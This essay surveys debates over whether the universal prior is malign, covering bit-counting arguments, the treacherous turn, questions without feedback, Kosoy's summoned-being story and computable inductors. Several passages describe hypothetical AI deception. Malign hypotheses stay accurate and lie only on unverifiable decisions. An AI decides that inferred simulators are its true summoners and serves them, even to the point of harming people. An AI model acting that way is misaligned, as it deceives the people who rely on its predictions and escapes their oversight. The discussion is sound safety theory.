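Christiano thought the comparison was still unfair, because the direct program searches many possible worlds while in the table the consequentialists rely on one universe and one lucky output rule. He proposed a program that also searches many worlds, but looks for a pattern that consequentialists could engineer to influence the prior, and prints what it finds there. This program would replace the first three rows of the table, which total 76 bits, or 61 after Cohen's revision.

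The search for a pattern and the search for important decisions then differ only in what they look for. "An important decision made with the universal prior" is complicated to define, but a civilisation can produce whichever pattern is easiest to define, such as the string that occurs most often or the most energetic events. Christiano thought it extremely likely that the pattern takes fewer bits to specify. He could hardly imagine a version of the direct program without an obviously simpler counterpart that a civilisation could exploit.

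He also questioned the last two rows for the consequentialists, which total 20 bits. This means that only one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior in this way, which he found "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". He added that the program can skip most of the bits for the decision to send a message if it looks for a feature that hardly ever occurs unless someone makes it for this purpose, because it then finds only the worlds where someone has made that decision.

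Cohen agreed that such a search would save a significant number of bits. But he thought it had to look for patterns that someone seems to have engineered, not just ones that someone could engineer. He thought it would also need to combine several beacons or choose between them, and then convert their physical form into a string of bits. His very preliminary guess was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

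That is close enough for the outcome to depend on the remaining guesses. Suppose the search for a beacon takes 20 bits, 10 fewer than Cohen's direct program. If the two decisions still take 20 bits, the consequentialist route takes 40 in total, and the direct program gets about a thousand times as much weight. If the search makes the 15 bits for the first decision unnecessary, the route takes 25 bits and gets 32 times as much weight as the direct program. Another six bits for decoding the beacon would put the direct program ahead again.

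Cohen and Christiano first disagreed about whether a civilisation could aim at an output tape. By the end, they were disagreeing about a difference of perhaps a dozen bits between two programs that neither had written. Cohen asked Christiano why the search for a message felt so much simpler to him than the search for important data, and the thread ends without an answer.

### Acting with a small probability

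Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about how much a civilisation has to give up. In Christiano's story, our descendants might decide at random whether to attempt the project, with a 1% chance of going ahead. They would lose only about 7 bits of weight, and in the other 99% of cases they would keep all their resources for other things.

Cohen thought this replaced rational choice with "tea leaves". An agent that gives 1% of its concern to some goal does not act as though only that goal mattered 1% of the time. He made a similar complaint about guessing the output rule. If one slot machine pays 0.9 for certain and another pays either 0 or 1 with equal chances, a sensible player takes the 0.9 rather than flipping a coin and then acting as if the second machine were sure to pay 1. Cohen suspected that Christiano overrode sensible behaviour like this at step after step, for a few bits each, until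 the agents' goals explained hardly anything they did.

He also thought that deciding at random whether to act reduces the expected gain and the expected loss by the same proportion. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes could pay an average of $1 for a 1% chance of getting them, but this is no better a bargain.

Christiano replied that influence over a prediction doesn't work like shoes. Suppose the consequentialists have odds of 1000 to 1 against the intended generator. Their share of the weight is 1000/1001, or 99.9%. If they halve the probability that they act, the odds fall to 500 to 1 and their share is 500/501, or 99.8%. They save half the resources and lose a tenth of a percentage point. In general, if their odds are $R$ to 1 when they always act, and they act with probability $a$, their share is

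$$\frac{aR}{1+aR}.$$

With $R=1000$, acting 1% of the time gives them about 91%, and acting 0.1% of the time gives them half. Christiano said that to show that consequentialists with a lead of $X$ bits won't control the prediction, one has to argue that they wouldn't try even if they needed to act in only $2^{-X}$ of worlds. He acknowledged that the calculation could fail if other consequentialists were competing for the same prediction, or if a third program had much more weight than the intended generator.

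Cohen still didn't see how a coin flip between two policies could be worth more than either policy. For ordinary decisions it can't be, since its value is the average of the two. Christiano answered that in this case the outcome depends on the probabilities themselves. The inductor reasons about a machine whose inhabitants act at random, so its prediction reflects how likely they were to act, not only what they did in one instance. The prediction is also a ratio of weights, so it doesn't change in proportion to the probability of acting. Cohen did not pursue the point further.

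The reply works only if the inductor's reasoning depends on the civilisation's policy. Christiano suggested that it could if the civilisation commits itself early enough for the inductor to reason about the commitment, if the civilisation is predictable, or if the inductor can simulate it. If none of these holds, he wrote, the whole project fails from the start.

### Run or reasoned about

Cohen's other main objection was that a treacherous turn would be suicidal. He pictured an inductor that runs many machines and stops each one when its output departs from the data. The inhabitants of a machine that is still running can infer that its output has matched the data so far, so their safest course is to carry on as before. Some of them might want to end the simulation at the right moment, on the chance of influencing the world outside, but many more would want to keep it going. The table therefore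 has a separate row for the treacherous turn. Its 5 bits mean that 31 of every 32 civilisations that try to control their output do so to survive.

Christiano answered that nobody runs these machines. He was describing the true universal prior, which he thought would matter in practice to systems that reason abstractly about what it contains. Such a system only thinks about the civilisation, which doesn't cease to exist when a prediction is wrong. He also noted that the same inhabitants live in infinitely many machines with different output rules, so even if someone did switch one off, the others would remain.

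Christiano also rejected Cohen's picture of the timing. He thought a machine that had been printing accurate data all along by coincidence was much less likely than one that hadn't started printing yet, just as the intended generator prints nothing until someone builds the camera. Its inhabitants therefore have a stream to write, rather than just one to leave alone. Cohen had already objected that a machine needs extra instructions to recognise when to start, which he put at 18 bits in his table. Cohen said he would resist the urge to start a long tangent on whether it makes a difference to be simulated or merely imagined, and neither of them settled the question.

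Christiano's answer removes the threat of being switched off, but it also makes the civilisation's motive harder to explain. If the inductor only reasons about the civilisation, the civilisation cannot causally affect the inductor. The civilisation then has a reason to write messages only if its choice is correlated closely enough with what the inductor concludes about it, and if it treats that correlation as a reason to act. Christiano wrote that if only a small fraction of agents think this way, the consequentialists lose some weight, and if none do, "the whole argument breaks down".

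He described an intermediate case that he considered in some sense the most robust version of the argument. The inductor might simulate the early history of some civilisations to find out whether they commit to influencing the prior. A civilisation that may be in such a simulation has an ordinary causal reason to commit, because the inductor will detect the commitment and adjust its prediction. Simulating the early history takes much less computation than simulating the civilisation's whole future, but the inductor still has to predict whether its members would keep the commitment.

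Neither Cohen's post nor Christiano's had discussed these questions, and Christiano expected them to be the main point of disagreement for many people. He thought the comparison between the camera and the beacon was a "blow-out" in the consequentialists' favour. About the wider argument, he was most unsure whether any sophisticated civilisation would have a motive to try.

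## The reviews of 2021 and 2022

LessWrong users reassess older posts each year. *2020 Review*, the announcement for posts from 2020, scheduled discussion to end on 11 January 2022 and voting to end on 25 January. Xu's post received three reviews. John Wentworth, who won $200 for his, argued that the error bound on Solomonoff induction limits what malign agents can do. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI who won $100 in a later round, thought the danger had little to do with Solomonoff induction. The third reviewer asked for a count that nobody had made.

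### What more data can remove

Xu had conceded that consequentialists can't predict well in every possible world, but thought they could give up accuracy in worlds they don't care about to gain it in those they do. In his review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Wentworth replied that the inductor's error bound is too strong for this to work. In any world that a program can generate, no computable method predicts better than the inductor in the long run. Agents who specialise in one world still lose weight there each time they depart from the truth, so in the limit they have "zero degrees of freedom" to use for influence. Wentworth concluded that enough data, supplied before anyone asks the inductor for an answer, must remove the malign agents, but that nobody can compute how much is enough.

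How much this helps depends on which predictions matter. If the intended generator is 1000 bits long, the inductor can give the wrong bit a probability of one half or more about 1386 times at most, which is very few in a stream of a trillion bits. But the consequentialists would save their errors for important decisions, and if a user makes only ten of those, the bound allows the inductor to be wrong about all ten. Recording a billion unimportant bits first may not help, because a program that misleads the user only about a decision next year will match the data perfectly until then.

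The bound also applies only to the ideal inductor. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that computable approximations to Solomonoff prediction do not always converge, so the bound may not hold for a system that people could build.

Wentworth himself pointed out a large exception. No program can carry out Solomonoff induction, so the bound doesn't cover a world that contains a second inductor, or one in which events depend on the inductor's predictions. His examples include AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions and so affects its own future data, and Predict-O-Matic, a story about a predictor whose forecasts can be self-fulfilling.

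Suppose a bank has an even chance of failing, and the consequentialists put the chance at 90%. If nobody reacts, they lose about three-quarters of a bit on average against a rival that predicts 50%. If depositors read the forecast and withdraw enough money to raise the chance to 90%, the consequentialists instead gain about half a bit, so changing the world has also increased their weight.

Since real people react to predictions, Wentworth accepted that the prior could be malign in practice. But he thought Solomonoff induction was malign only in certain environments, and that having malign agents among its hypotheses was not enough to make it so. On this view, researchers couldn't solve the problem by repairing the inductor alone, without considering what people ask it to do and how the world responds.

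Theorists already knew that Solomonoff induction works badly in worlds that contain the inductor itself. Wentworth went further and expected that a good general method for such worlds would also eliminate the malign agents, without any separate work.

### Decisions without feedback

Christiano replied that malign behaviour requires only that there are important decisions on which users can't get feedback, and that agents in the prior can recognise those decisions. The agents can then predict accurately in all other cases.

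For example, suppose an inductor answers 1000 questions, and the true answers to 990 of them later enter the data. The other ten are about which sites will still hold nuclear waste safely in 10,000 years. A program that is right about the 990 and lies about the ten ends up with the same weight as one that is right about all 1000. The error bound doesn't count the ten lies, because it compares predictions only with bits that arrive. The example doesn't depend on a second inductor or a self-fulfilling forecast.

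This strengthens the last premise of the 2016 argument. Christiano had expected the consequentialists to sacrifice some of their weight in a treacherous turn, but on a question without feedback they sacrifice nothing. He agreed with Wentworth that malignness doesn't matter if users get feedback on every important decision early enough to recover from a catastrophe.

Christiano also doubted that a better treatment of self-reference would solve the problem. He considered replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Reasoners with one can model worlds that contain reasoners like them, but Christiano thought they would face an identical problem. He added that a creature in a fully computable universe would also be vulnerable if it used mathematics to estimate features of the universal prior.

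Wentworth's answer did not address the oracle, but he said that feedback came closer to the central issue than his own explanation had. He understood feedback as information. People must be able to identify the right decision for every class of problems that an agent in the prior could recognise. They could then build a set of training data that removes the malign agents beforehand, and catastrophes would not be central to the question.

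Christiano answered that people also have to find the relevant cases. They might find them in advance through adversarial training, searching for inputs on which a system fails and then training it on those. Or they might correct the system after it makes mistakes, provided that no mistake is catastrophic. If they can do neither, the first failure could be fatal even though anyone could have recognised the right answer. By this point, he and Wentworth both thought the danger lay in decisions that malign agents can pick out and people can't check or train on. Wentworth's stronger claim had lost much of its support, since people can't use a method for handling self-reference to find out which answer about the waste site is true.

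### The summoned being

Kosoy objected to Xu's description of the prior. Xu had called it "very strange" and thought that a penalty on running time might help, and that the problem might be irrelevant because the prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy thought the attack would threaten any sufficiently powerful AI that is a Cartesian agent, meaning one whose hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, as if it stood outside the world.

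Kosoy told a story instead of offering a formal analysis. Such an AI would have to reason about universes that it couldn't simulate precisely, so none of the hypotheses it could work out in full would be true. Solomonoff induction avoids this difficulty because it has unlimited computing power, and she thought this made the conclusion falsely appear to result from Solomonoff induction itself.

In the story, you wake without memories inside a chalk circle. Seven wizards explain that they summoned you, a being of godlike intelligence, to stop creatures from another realm breaking into their world. You find that you want to help whoever summoned you, and the wizards' problem soon looks easy. But you can't explain why you are this being and not one of the wizards, or a milkmaid in a nearby village. As a Cartesian agent, you need a theory that predicts your own observations, which depend on who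 you are as well as on the laws of the world.

You therefore study which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations tend to do, which Kosoy calls metacosmology. You discover that many of these civilisations would simulate a world like yours from the summoned being's point of view. They would store the simulation in the simplest parts of their universe that they can control, so that you would conclude that you are in it. You decide that they are your real summoners and prepare to give them what they want. In an alternative ending, you expect them to alter the simulation later, so that your world stops following its apparent laws.

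Nobody in the story runs every program or waits for alien life to evolve. Kosoy listed three conditions for the attack:

1. The agent prefers simple explanations.
2. The agent is Cartesian.
3. The agent can reason well enough to work out metacosmology.

She thought every powerful agent needs the first, so the attack could also work on speed priors and neural networks. She considered it very dangerous to rely on the third being absent, because that protection would disappear as systems became more capable. A robust defence would therefore probably have to remove the second.

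### Why bridge rules favour the simulators

The simulation hypothesis adds little to what the laws of the wizards' world already explain, except for why you see that world from one position in it. In Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy described the same gap in ordinary physics. A physical theory may be short and elegant, but it describes fields and particles, not what you will see when you turn your head by two degrees. To predict that, a Cartesian agent has to add a bridge rule that translates the theory into observations, and Kosoy called this translation "something monstrous".

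Only the intended generator has to contain the bridge rule, since the simulators can work it out for themselves. Suppose that our physics takes 1000 bits, the bridge rule 800 and our location 100, so that the intended generator takes 1900 bits. Suppose also that the simulators' universe takes 100 bits, their output channel 20, and their selection of our physics and location the same 1100 bits that these take in the intended generator. The simulators' total is then 1220 bits, which is 680 fewer and favors them by odds of more than $10^{200}$ to 1. Without the bridge rule, the intended generator would take only 1100 bits, 120 fewer than the simulators' total.

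These figures are invented, but they show why the diagnosis changes the debate. Christiano and Xu had mentioned this burden on the intended generator but had not estimated it. In Kosoy's view, the bridge rule gives malign hypotheses their advantage.

Cartesian agents also go wrong when no simulators are involved. In Kosoy's example from the interview, a towel covers an AI's camera and all the pixels turn black. The AI considers the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, after which a constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this, because the laws of nature would need a complicated exception to depend on one camera. But in the AI's own data, "all pixels black" is a very simple event, so the exception adds only a few bits to the hypothesis. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a related fault, that the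 universal prior doesn't allow for running on a computer, and takes it as some support for the malignity argument.

### An agent that looks for its own code

Kosoy and Alexander Appel had proposed an alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021. It combines two ideas. The first, infra-Bayesianism, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected value across the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest.

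An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. Suppose the even-numbered bits of a stream follow a simple rule, and the odd-numbered bits match none of the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian agent may then fail to learn even the simple rule, because the odd bits disturb the weights of all its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state the rule for the even bits and allow any values for the odd ones. An agent needs something like this when its world is too large for it to model completely.

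Under the second idea, physicalism, an agent's hypotheses describe the world from outside, without reference to any observer. The agent knows its own source code and searches each described world for places where that code is running. If that world is the real one, the agent expects to see the inputs that the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere in a world, the agent can more or less ignore that world.

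The search replaces the bridge rule, so the hypotheses no longer contain one. In the example above, the intended generator would no longer need the 800 bits for its bridge rule, and probably not the 100 for its location either. The black pixels would also stop being special, because a description of the world from outside doesn't single out one camera. Kosoy expected this to remove the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, though not to eliminate them.

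A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* doubted that programmers would have such fine control over an AI's hypotheses. The human genome doesn't seem to build in one form of bridge rule over another, and the commenter supposed that people learn whatever bridge rules they have. Kosoy answered that programmers do control the hypotheses, because they write code that works well for some and badly for others. This is true in a broad sense, but it doesn't show how to make a network that learns from data adopt a physicalist point of view, which her remedy would require if the AI were such a network.

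Kosoy also thought a Cartesian agent might learn physicalism by itself. One of its hypotheses could be a physicalist agent that tries to increase its own weight as a hypothesis. This might help against simulators, but this second agent would have aims of its own. She thought this could lead to severe misalignment, though she had not worked out detailed examples.

### The conjectured agreement theorem

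The same commenter asked whether Kosoy would believe the simulators' story if she spent long enough on metacosmology and, if not, why another intelligent reasoner would. The commenter also asked why the AI couldn't invent a theory of induction that resists the attack if Kosoy could.

Kosoy answered that whether a Cartesian agent concludes it is in a simulation depends on who it is. The simulators have a reason to target the summoned being but hardly any to target the milkmaid, so the two can examine the same world and rationally disagree about whether it is a simulation. A user who finds the simulation hypothesis absurd therefore can't assume that an AI will too.

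She suspected that, under physicalism, there is a theorem guaranteeing that different agents in the same universe come to the same beliefs. The user and the AI would then agree, provided that both reason according to the theory. But she had neither a proof nor a precise statement of the theorem. Applying it to human users would also take a further argument, since they probably don't reason exactly in this way. *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists no post devoted to the theorem.

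### Would an AI act on such a belief?

The commenter had first doubted the being's motivation. In the story, the being wants to help whoever summoned it, in the abstract. The commenter thought a person in its place would probably form several attachments at once: to the chief wizard, to "my summoner" and to saving the world. These normally recommend the same actions. If a strange theory made them recommend different ones, the commenter expected the person to follow the vivid attachment to the wizard standing there. The commenter wrote that no argument about other universes would lead someone to stab members of their own family.

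Kosoy asked the commenter to imagine being highly confident that the simulators would send the whole family to heaven if the stabbing took place and to hell if it didn't. People already accept surgery and injections because they believe in the benefits, and some have done terrible things because they believed in a god's rewards. The commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of any such theory, because some doubt would always remain about whether metacosmology was worth relying on. Kosoy attributed this to our ignorance of metacosmology, and said we might feel differently if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

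The commenter suggested that an AI could notice when its motives conflict, then look for a plan that seems good in every respect, or stop and ask a person. Kosoy compared this to a confidence threshold, a rule that lets an AI act only if the hypotheses it takes seriously agree. If the AI takes every hypothesis seriously, some will always disagree and it will never act. But a Cartesian agent that ignores very improbable hypotheses will ignore the true one. With the 680-bit gap above, the intended generator would have a weight of about $10^{-205}$, far below any usable threshold.

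### Within thirty bits

Kosoy thought that physicalism would make such thresholds usable again. Christiano wrote that thresholds don't work once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability. That leaves a billionth for everything else, so physicalism would have to bring the length of the benign hypothesis's description within about 30 bits of the malign one's. He didn't think that removing bridge rules would be enough, because the malign hypotheses would still benefit from the anthropic update.

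Kosoy asked what the malign hypothesis could explain without bridge rules, since only the laws of physics would be left and the true hypothesis already states them. Christiano did not answer this directly, but one possible answer follows from Xu's figures. If between one in a million and one in a billion universes contain people who use a suitable prior, simulators who consider only those universes save 20 to 30 bits when they select our physics.

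In the example, the intended generator now takes 1000 bits. The simulators take the same 1000, plus 120 for their own universe and channel, minus the 20 to 30 they save, so their total is 90 to 100 bits longer. If they also save 100 bits by ignoring lifeless universes, their total is equal to the intended generator's or up to 10 bits shorter. The intended generator satisfies Christiano's condition in both cases. The result depends on invented lengths, and neither Christiano nor Kosoy did such a calculation, but it suggests that her repair could be sufficient even if it leaves some of the anthropic update in place.

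Christiano favoured a different remedy, in which an agent judges its actions by their consequences for what it values and uses induction only to work out those consequences. Suppose an AI gives odds of 999 to 1 that it is in a simulation where its choice affects nothing it values. Otherwise, its choice affects eight billion people. An AI that weighs consequences acts for the sake of the eight billion, even though it expects its observations to come from the simulation.

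Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian physicalism already evaluates policies in roughly this way. Christiano warned that the vulnerability returns if the AI's values are defined by induction from its experience, for example, if it learns what to value by observing a person.

### Christiano's concession

In the same discussion, Christiano agreed that a malign universal prior probably won't matter much in practice. The problem arises when an inductor is much weaker than the agents inside its own prior, and he thought designers would want to avoid that situation for other reasons.

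An AI developer tries to make a system as intelligent as the available computing power allows. If the system uses that power to find and run a hypothesis much more intelligent than itself, it is using the power very badly. Deleting the malign hypotheses would make the system even less capable, which matters to a developer with competitors. It is better to build a system that is as capable as anything it could run.

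Kosoy objected that the inductor doesn't run the attackers. Like the summoned being, it only reasons about what they would do, so it wastes no computing power. Christiano granted that this was better and "not completely pathological". But he still thought it a bad way to learn about the world, because the system could learn what those other reasoners had learned and apply it itself.

She then asked about a case with good evidence. If the only explanation for the exact strength of electromagnetism were that simulators like to simulate worlds with that value, wouldn't it be rational to reason about the simulators? No one in the thread answered this question.

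Christiano's reason is based on how he expects competent designers to use computing power. It weakens the practical claim that people who build AI need to worry about simulated civilisations in particular. It gives no reason to think that the universal prior itself is benign, and it offers little reassurance about a system whose designers use their resources badly.

### How many simulators, how many users

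The third review, which the Alignment Forum's *Reviews 2020* includes among the formal reviews, gave a different reason for doubt. The reviewer enjoyed Xu's post but didn't think the argument held up, and referred readers to Veedrac's comment. The reviewer wrote that quantities are hard to compare in a verbal argument, and asked how many universes full of consequentialists there are among programs shorter than some length $m$, and how many people who make decisions with the prior there are among programs shorter than $n$. None of the objections that Xu had anticipated addresses these questions, and the reviewer asked for at least an attempt at numerical estimates.

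The number of users matters for the same reason as in Veedrac's objection. The simulators have to divide a fixed weight among everyone they want to influence, so if there are enough users, the intended generators outweigh the simulators, however intelligent the simulators are.

In the terms of Christiano's 2016 argument, the reviewer was asking for the total weight of the consequentialists and the total weight of all the intended generators that compete with them. Cohen's 2021 table gives neither total. He compared two programs that both have to select the same user from the same list, so the length of the list didn't affect his comparison, though it does matter when the competitor is the intended generator.

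The reviewer added in passing that the simulators and the users of the prior might even live in the same program, because only a universe that allows enormous computations could contain people who use the prior. This would simplify the count, because the program's length would affect both weights equally. Suppose a program of 100 bits generates a universe with both simulators and users. One output rule in $2^{20}$ reads a signal that the simulators control, and one in $2^{60}$ reads the data stream of some user. The total weights are $2^{-120}$ for the simulators and $2^{-160}$ for the users, so the simulators have an advantage of 40 bits on average, and would have the same advantage if the program took 1000 bits.

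The length of the universe cancels out, leaving a comparison close to the one between a camera and a beacon that Christiano had put to Cohen, except that all the users' cameras now count together. If there were $2^{40}$ times as many users, each with a data stream as easy to read as before, the simulators would lose their entire lead.

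## Does the argument survive when nobody can compute the prior?

Strictly speaking, the universal prior may have no users. No computer can evaluate it, so a civilisation whose universe follows computable laws can't use it. In 2018, Mikulik doubted that people would act on the true prior. Two later posts in the index *Malign Prior Arguments* address this problem directly: Charlie Steiner's *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal* (August 2022), and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (August 2024), by the user nostalgebraist.

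### Steiner's estimate

Steiner's initial intuition was that the prior was harmless, because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds for the few simple ones to manipulate. He changed his mind after checking this with rough estimates.

Steiner compared two explanations of one observer's experiences. Someone who takes in ten million bits a second for 80 years accumulates about $10^{16}$ bits. Describing the Earth, which contains about $10^{51}$ electrons, would take far more bits than writing down the experiences themselves. So an honest program simulates the whole universe, whose laws might take only a few hundred bits, and then picks out the observer. If the observer is a simple computer, describing its architecture takes at most a few thousand bits more. The program also needs a code that distinguishes this computer from similar ones with different memories. That code could be very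 long if every quantum event splits the world into branches. Steiner notes that listening to a Geiger counter for a few years yields $10^8$ random bits.

The manipulators' program simulates a different universe with unlimited computing power and reads from a location that its inhabitants would find obvious. Their code only has to pick out the observer from among the people who use the universal prior. Steiner concludes that the manipulators will control the result if just one person in our universe ever uses it. If everyone like that person uses it, the manipulators gain nothing by considering only users, and the prediction is probably safe. But the first user, or one whose decision changes the world, stands out from the rest and is again easy to target.

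This is the anthropic update in another form, and the long code matters less than it appears to. If chance events make the code long, the one person who uses the prior also exists in a vast number of branches, each with a different record, and the manipulators have to match the right record too. They save only the logarithm of the share of observers who use the prior. If that share is one in $10^{30}$, they save about 100 bits, less than the few hundred that Steiner allows for their own universe. They would have to save the rest on the rules for reading out the data, where he expects them to have only a modest advantage.

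A commenter doubted that a universe with so much computing power could be as simple as ours. Steiner pointed to a short program that runs every other program by advancing the first one a step, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. The commenter replied that such a program runs any particular program extremely slowly, and that the manipulators must finish their calculations before anything reads their output. Steiner's example shows that a short program can do unlimited computation, but it doesn't give the inhabitants any way to use that computation for their own purposes.

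### Worlds with an oracle

Steiner saw that the manipulators can't simulate a true user of the prior from start to finish, since they would have to simulate themselves too. He proposes that they instead simulate worlds that are computable except for one oracle, a device that correctly answers questions about the universal prior. Such a world is an ordinary computation until someone consults the oracle. The manipulators run it up to that moment and note the data the user is about to enter. They then write the same data in their own universe, followed by the continuation they want.

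The simulators can't compute the oracle's answer. But if they hold nearly all the weight for those data, they know roughly what it will be, because their own predictions largely determine it. Otherwise, they can continue the simulation separately for each possible answer. Ten one-bit answers produce 1024 versions, so selecting the right one takes 10 more bits. The honest program can't compute the answers either and needs the same 10 bits, so the extra bits don't change how the two compare.

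This avoids the problem of self-simulation, but only for users who have an oracle. Steiner adds that a civilisation with enough computing power could do without an oracle if it were willing to pause everything else while it ran an approximation large enough to include the manipulators' program.

He granted that the prior is malign for someone who comes across an oracle and trusts it with an important decision. But he denied that this matters for AI safety, because we have no oracle, and the approximations we do have, such as neural networks of fixed size, leave out programs they can't run. He thought that an AI which merely reasoned about the manipulators would also be hard to mislead, because it couldn't tell what they would write without running their universe and many others like it.

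A commenter asked why that should be so hard, given that people can already speculate about what the manipulators would do. Steiner answered that beings in a simple universe need not have simple desires, as our own case shows, and that the long-term effects of a string of bits are usually unclear. He allowed for exceptions, such as a bomb rigged to destroy the universe if the oracle returned a 1, where one might expect the manipulators to return a 0. So his reassurance depends on how many important decisions have consequences that outsiders would clearly want or want to avoid.

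### nostalgebraist's problem

Two years later, nostalgebraist asked how the usual statement of the argument could be literally true. The problem has five steps:

1. The universal prior is uncomputable.
2. The agents in the argument live inside programs, so they can neither calculate the prior nor simulate someone who does.
3. Christiano and Xu nevertheless describe these agents as searching other universes for people who use it.
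4. If the users' universes contain uncomputable processes, the agents can't search them. If they don't, the people there must be using some computable substitute.
5. The agents' output affects the universal prior, but their reasons for choosing one output over another concern the substitute, and nobody has shown that they can affect that.

Steiner's construction partly answers the fourth step, since agents can search a world that contains an oracle, up to the moment someone first consults it. The fifth step is more serious for anyone who expects real users to have only approximations of the prior.

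nostalgebraist gave two reasons why a substitute might be out of the agents' reach. Agents who simulate its users will find that the simulation runs too slowly to be of use, because it has to contain the agents' own universe. And people who design a method of prediction for practical use will favour programs that give answers quickly, whereas a program that simulates a whole universe is short but slow.

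### An inductor with limits

Suppose an inductor feeds its reference machine every possible string of 200 bits and runs each for $10^{60}$ steps. It keeps the strings whose output matches the data so far and predicts from what they print next. A program of $k$ bits begins $2^{200-k}$ of the strings, so it has its usual weight of $2^{-k}$. All of this is computable. The total work is

$$2^{200}\times 10^{60}\approx 1.6\times 10^{120}\ \text{steps.}$$

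Suppose that agents evolve inside one of the programs, which is 128 bits long, as Xu estimates. Their universe runs for at most $10^{60}$ steps. They may know how the inductor works, since the description above is only a few lines long. But even if they devoted their entire universe to running it, they would have less than one step for each string. They would never see what the other programs print, or see a copy of themselves reach the present.

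This is the slowdown that nostalgebraist described. In such a simulation, the agents' copies are always far behind the agents, so by the time it shows when and where the inductor reads the agents' output, that moment has already passed for them. Self-simulation is still possible. According to *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), physicists commonly suppose that our universe can contain a subsystem that implements any given Turing machine. If our universe is computable, those subsystems could include one that runs the universe's own program, but it would still lag behind the universe.

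The agents could run a smaller version. Suppose life takes $10^{50}$ steps to arise. If they run each string for that long, they have time for $10^{10}$ strings, which is enough to cover every 33-bit string. Their own program is longer than that, and perhaps every other program that contains life is too. If so, they would be studying an inductor without any manipulators, which would be a poor guide to the real one.

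Better algorithms can't remove every limit. No program can hold more than half of the remaining weight, compute within its $10^{60}$ steps which next bit the inductor gives the higher probability, and print the other one. If one did, the inductor would favour the printed bit, because most of the weight would be on that bit, and the program's calculation would be wrong. But this only rules out agents who want to contradict the forecast. Agents who want the inductor to predict a 1 can reason that they hold most of the weight, print a 1, and correctly expect the inductor to favour it.

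They can work out other things without running the inductor. If they know the reference machine and have found the shortest program for their universe and output channel, they know their own weight. If they can also tell that the intended generator takes 148 bits, they know their odds against it are about a million to one. They can't check every other string for a better competitor, but they can make an estimate. To find the user's data, they need to simulate the user's world only up to the first prediction, as in Steiner's construction, so they can stop before the inductor's $10^{120}$ steps begin.

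So agents might manipulate this inductor even though they can't run it. Their program is within the inductor's limits, so their output affects its predictions directly, and they may know enough about the user to choose a useful output. The fifth step of the problem therefore doesn't hold for every substitute. But this user has $2^{200}$ times as much computing power as the agents' whole universe. The agents can find the user only if the user's history before the first prediction is short enough to simulate or simple enough to reason about.

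The user also has to spend the computing power in this particular way. For the same amount of work, a second inductor could run all strings of 300 bits for about $8\times 10^{29}$ steps each. If life takes $10^{50}$ steps to arise, none of those programs would contain agents. A practical designer might well prefer the second inductor, which considers far more hypotheses, and this is the situation nostalgebraist expected.

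Someone replied that methods of induction don't have to favour fast programs, since physicists accept theories that take enormously long to compute. Physicists do accept such theories, but without first running them in full. They reason about what the theories imply, and an inductor that did the same would not face the limits in the example.

### Reasoning about a prior that nobody can run

Christiano had allowed for this in his comments on Cohen's post, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He wrote that agents with enough computing power could simulate the users directly. He thought they more likely couldn't, and that finding the users would then be "an incredibly complex scientific project" lasting billions of years. Since he was describing systems that only reason about the prior, the users wouldn't be running the agents either. In the discussion with nostalgebraist,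 one commenter concluded that a user's reasoning may be short enough for the agents to simulate, without any chain of universes inside universes.

nostalgebraist doubted that an agent could know enough. In general, if one candidate in a search understands the whole search well enough to steer it, there seems to be no need for the search, because one could just ask that candidate for the answer. The malignity argument requires a gap between the ability needed to use the prior and the lesser ability needed to influence it.

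The main critic thought such gaps were common. For example, an expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess which signals the officials trust and where the other nine advisers are weak, without simulating the whole government. Someone objected that the other nine can do the same, so the expert must also reason about their reasoning. The critic answered that this makes the situation a game, and that some people play games better than others. The example shows that an agent can gain influence without a full simulation, but not how much knowledge it needs when the other players are all the programs in the prior.

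Another commenter imagined several people who each receive different facts about a pyramid and have to find its volume. A good geometer can work out which of them have enough information without modelling anyone's thoughts. The commenter speculated that agents might similarly work out which universes are common and what their inhabitants would write. But the pyramid has one volume that all competent geometers will agree on. The agents have a shared answer only if the facts about universes determine what everyone will do, and nobody in the discussion proved that they do.

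One commenter gave a more technical reply, that people can use the prior in a fairly clear sense, by approximating it from below or by running random code to sample from it. nostalgebraist answered that they can never tell how close the approximation is. The commenter mostly agreed, and added that samples don't give the conditional probabilities that predictions require. If the shortest program for a recording takes 300 bits, running random code might take around $2^{300}$ attempts to match it once. Neth also argued that computable approximations don't always converge, so the agents can't work out what someone will predict just from knowing that they use "an approximation".

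### Approximations inside approximations

The main critic's central defence was that theorists often study an ideal case first and correct for the differences later. We don't know how the agents will approximate the prior, but we can assume they will do it competently.

nostalgebraist replied that an idealisation is safe only when small errors have small effects. The equation $\epsilon x^2+x-1=0$ has two solutions for every small $\epsilon$ other than zero, but only one when $\epsilon$ is exactly zero. Someone who began by setting $\epsilon$ to zero would miss a solution completely. Mathematicians call this a singular perturbation. nostalgebraist's own example was the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing, which strongly affects the forces on the wing even though it takes up almost no space.

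nostalgebraist suspected that the malignity argument was a case of this kind. If agents could compute the prior exactly, the prior they reasoned about would be the same one that contains them, and there would be only one object to study. If they use an approximation, it contains other programs, whose inhabitants may need a coarser approximation, and so on down. What happens at the top depends on the entire series. Someone has to find out whether the series settles down, and whether the errors stay small along the way.

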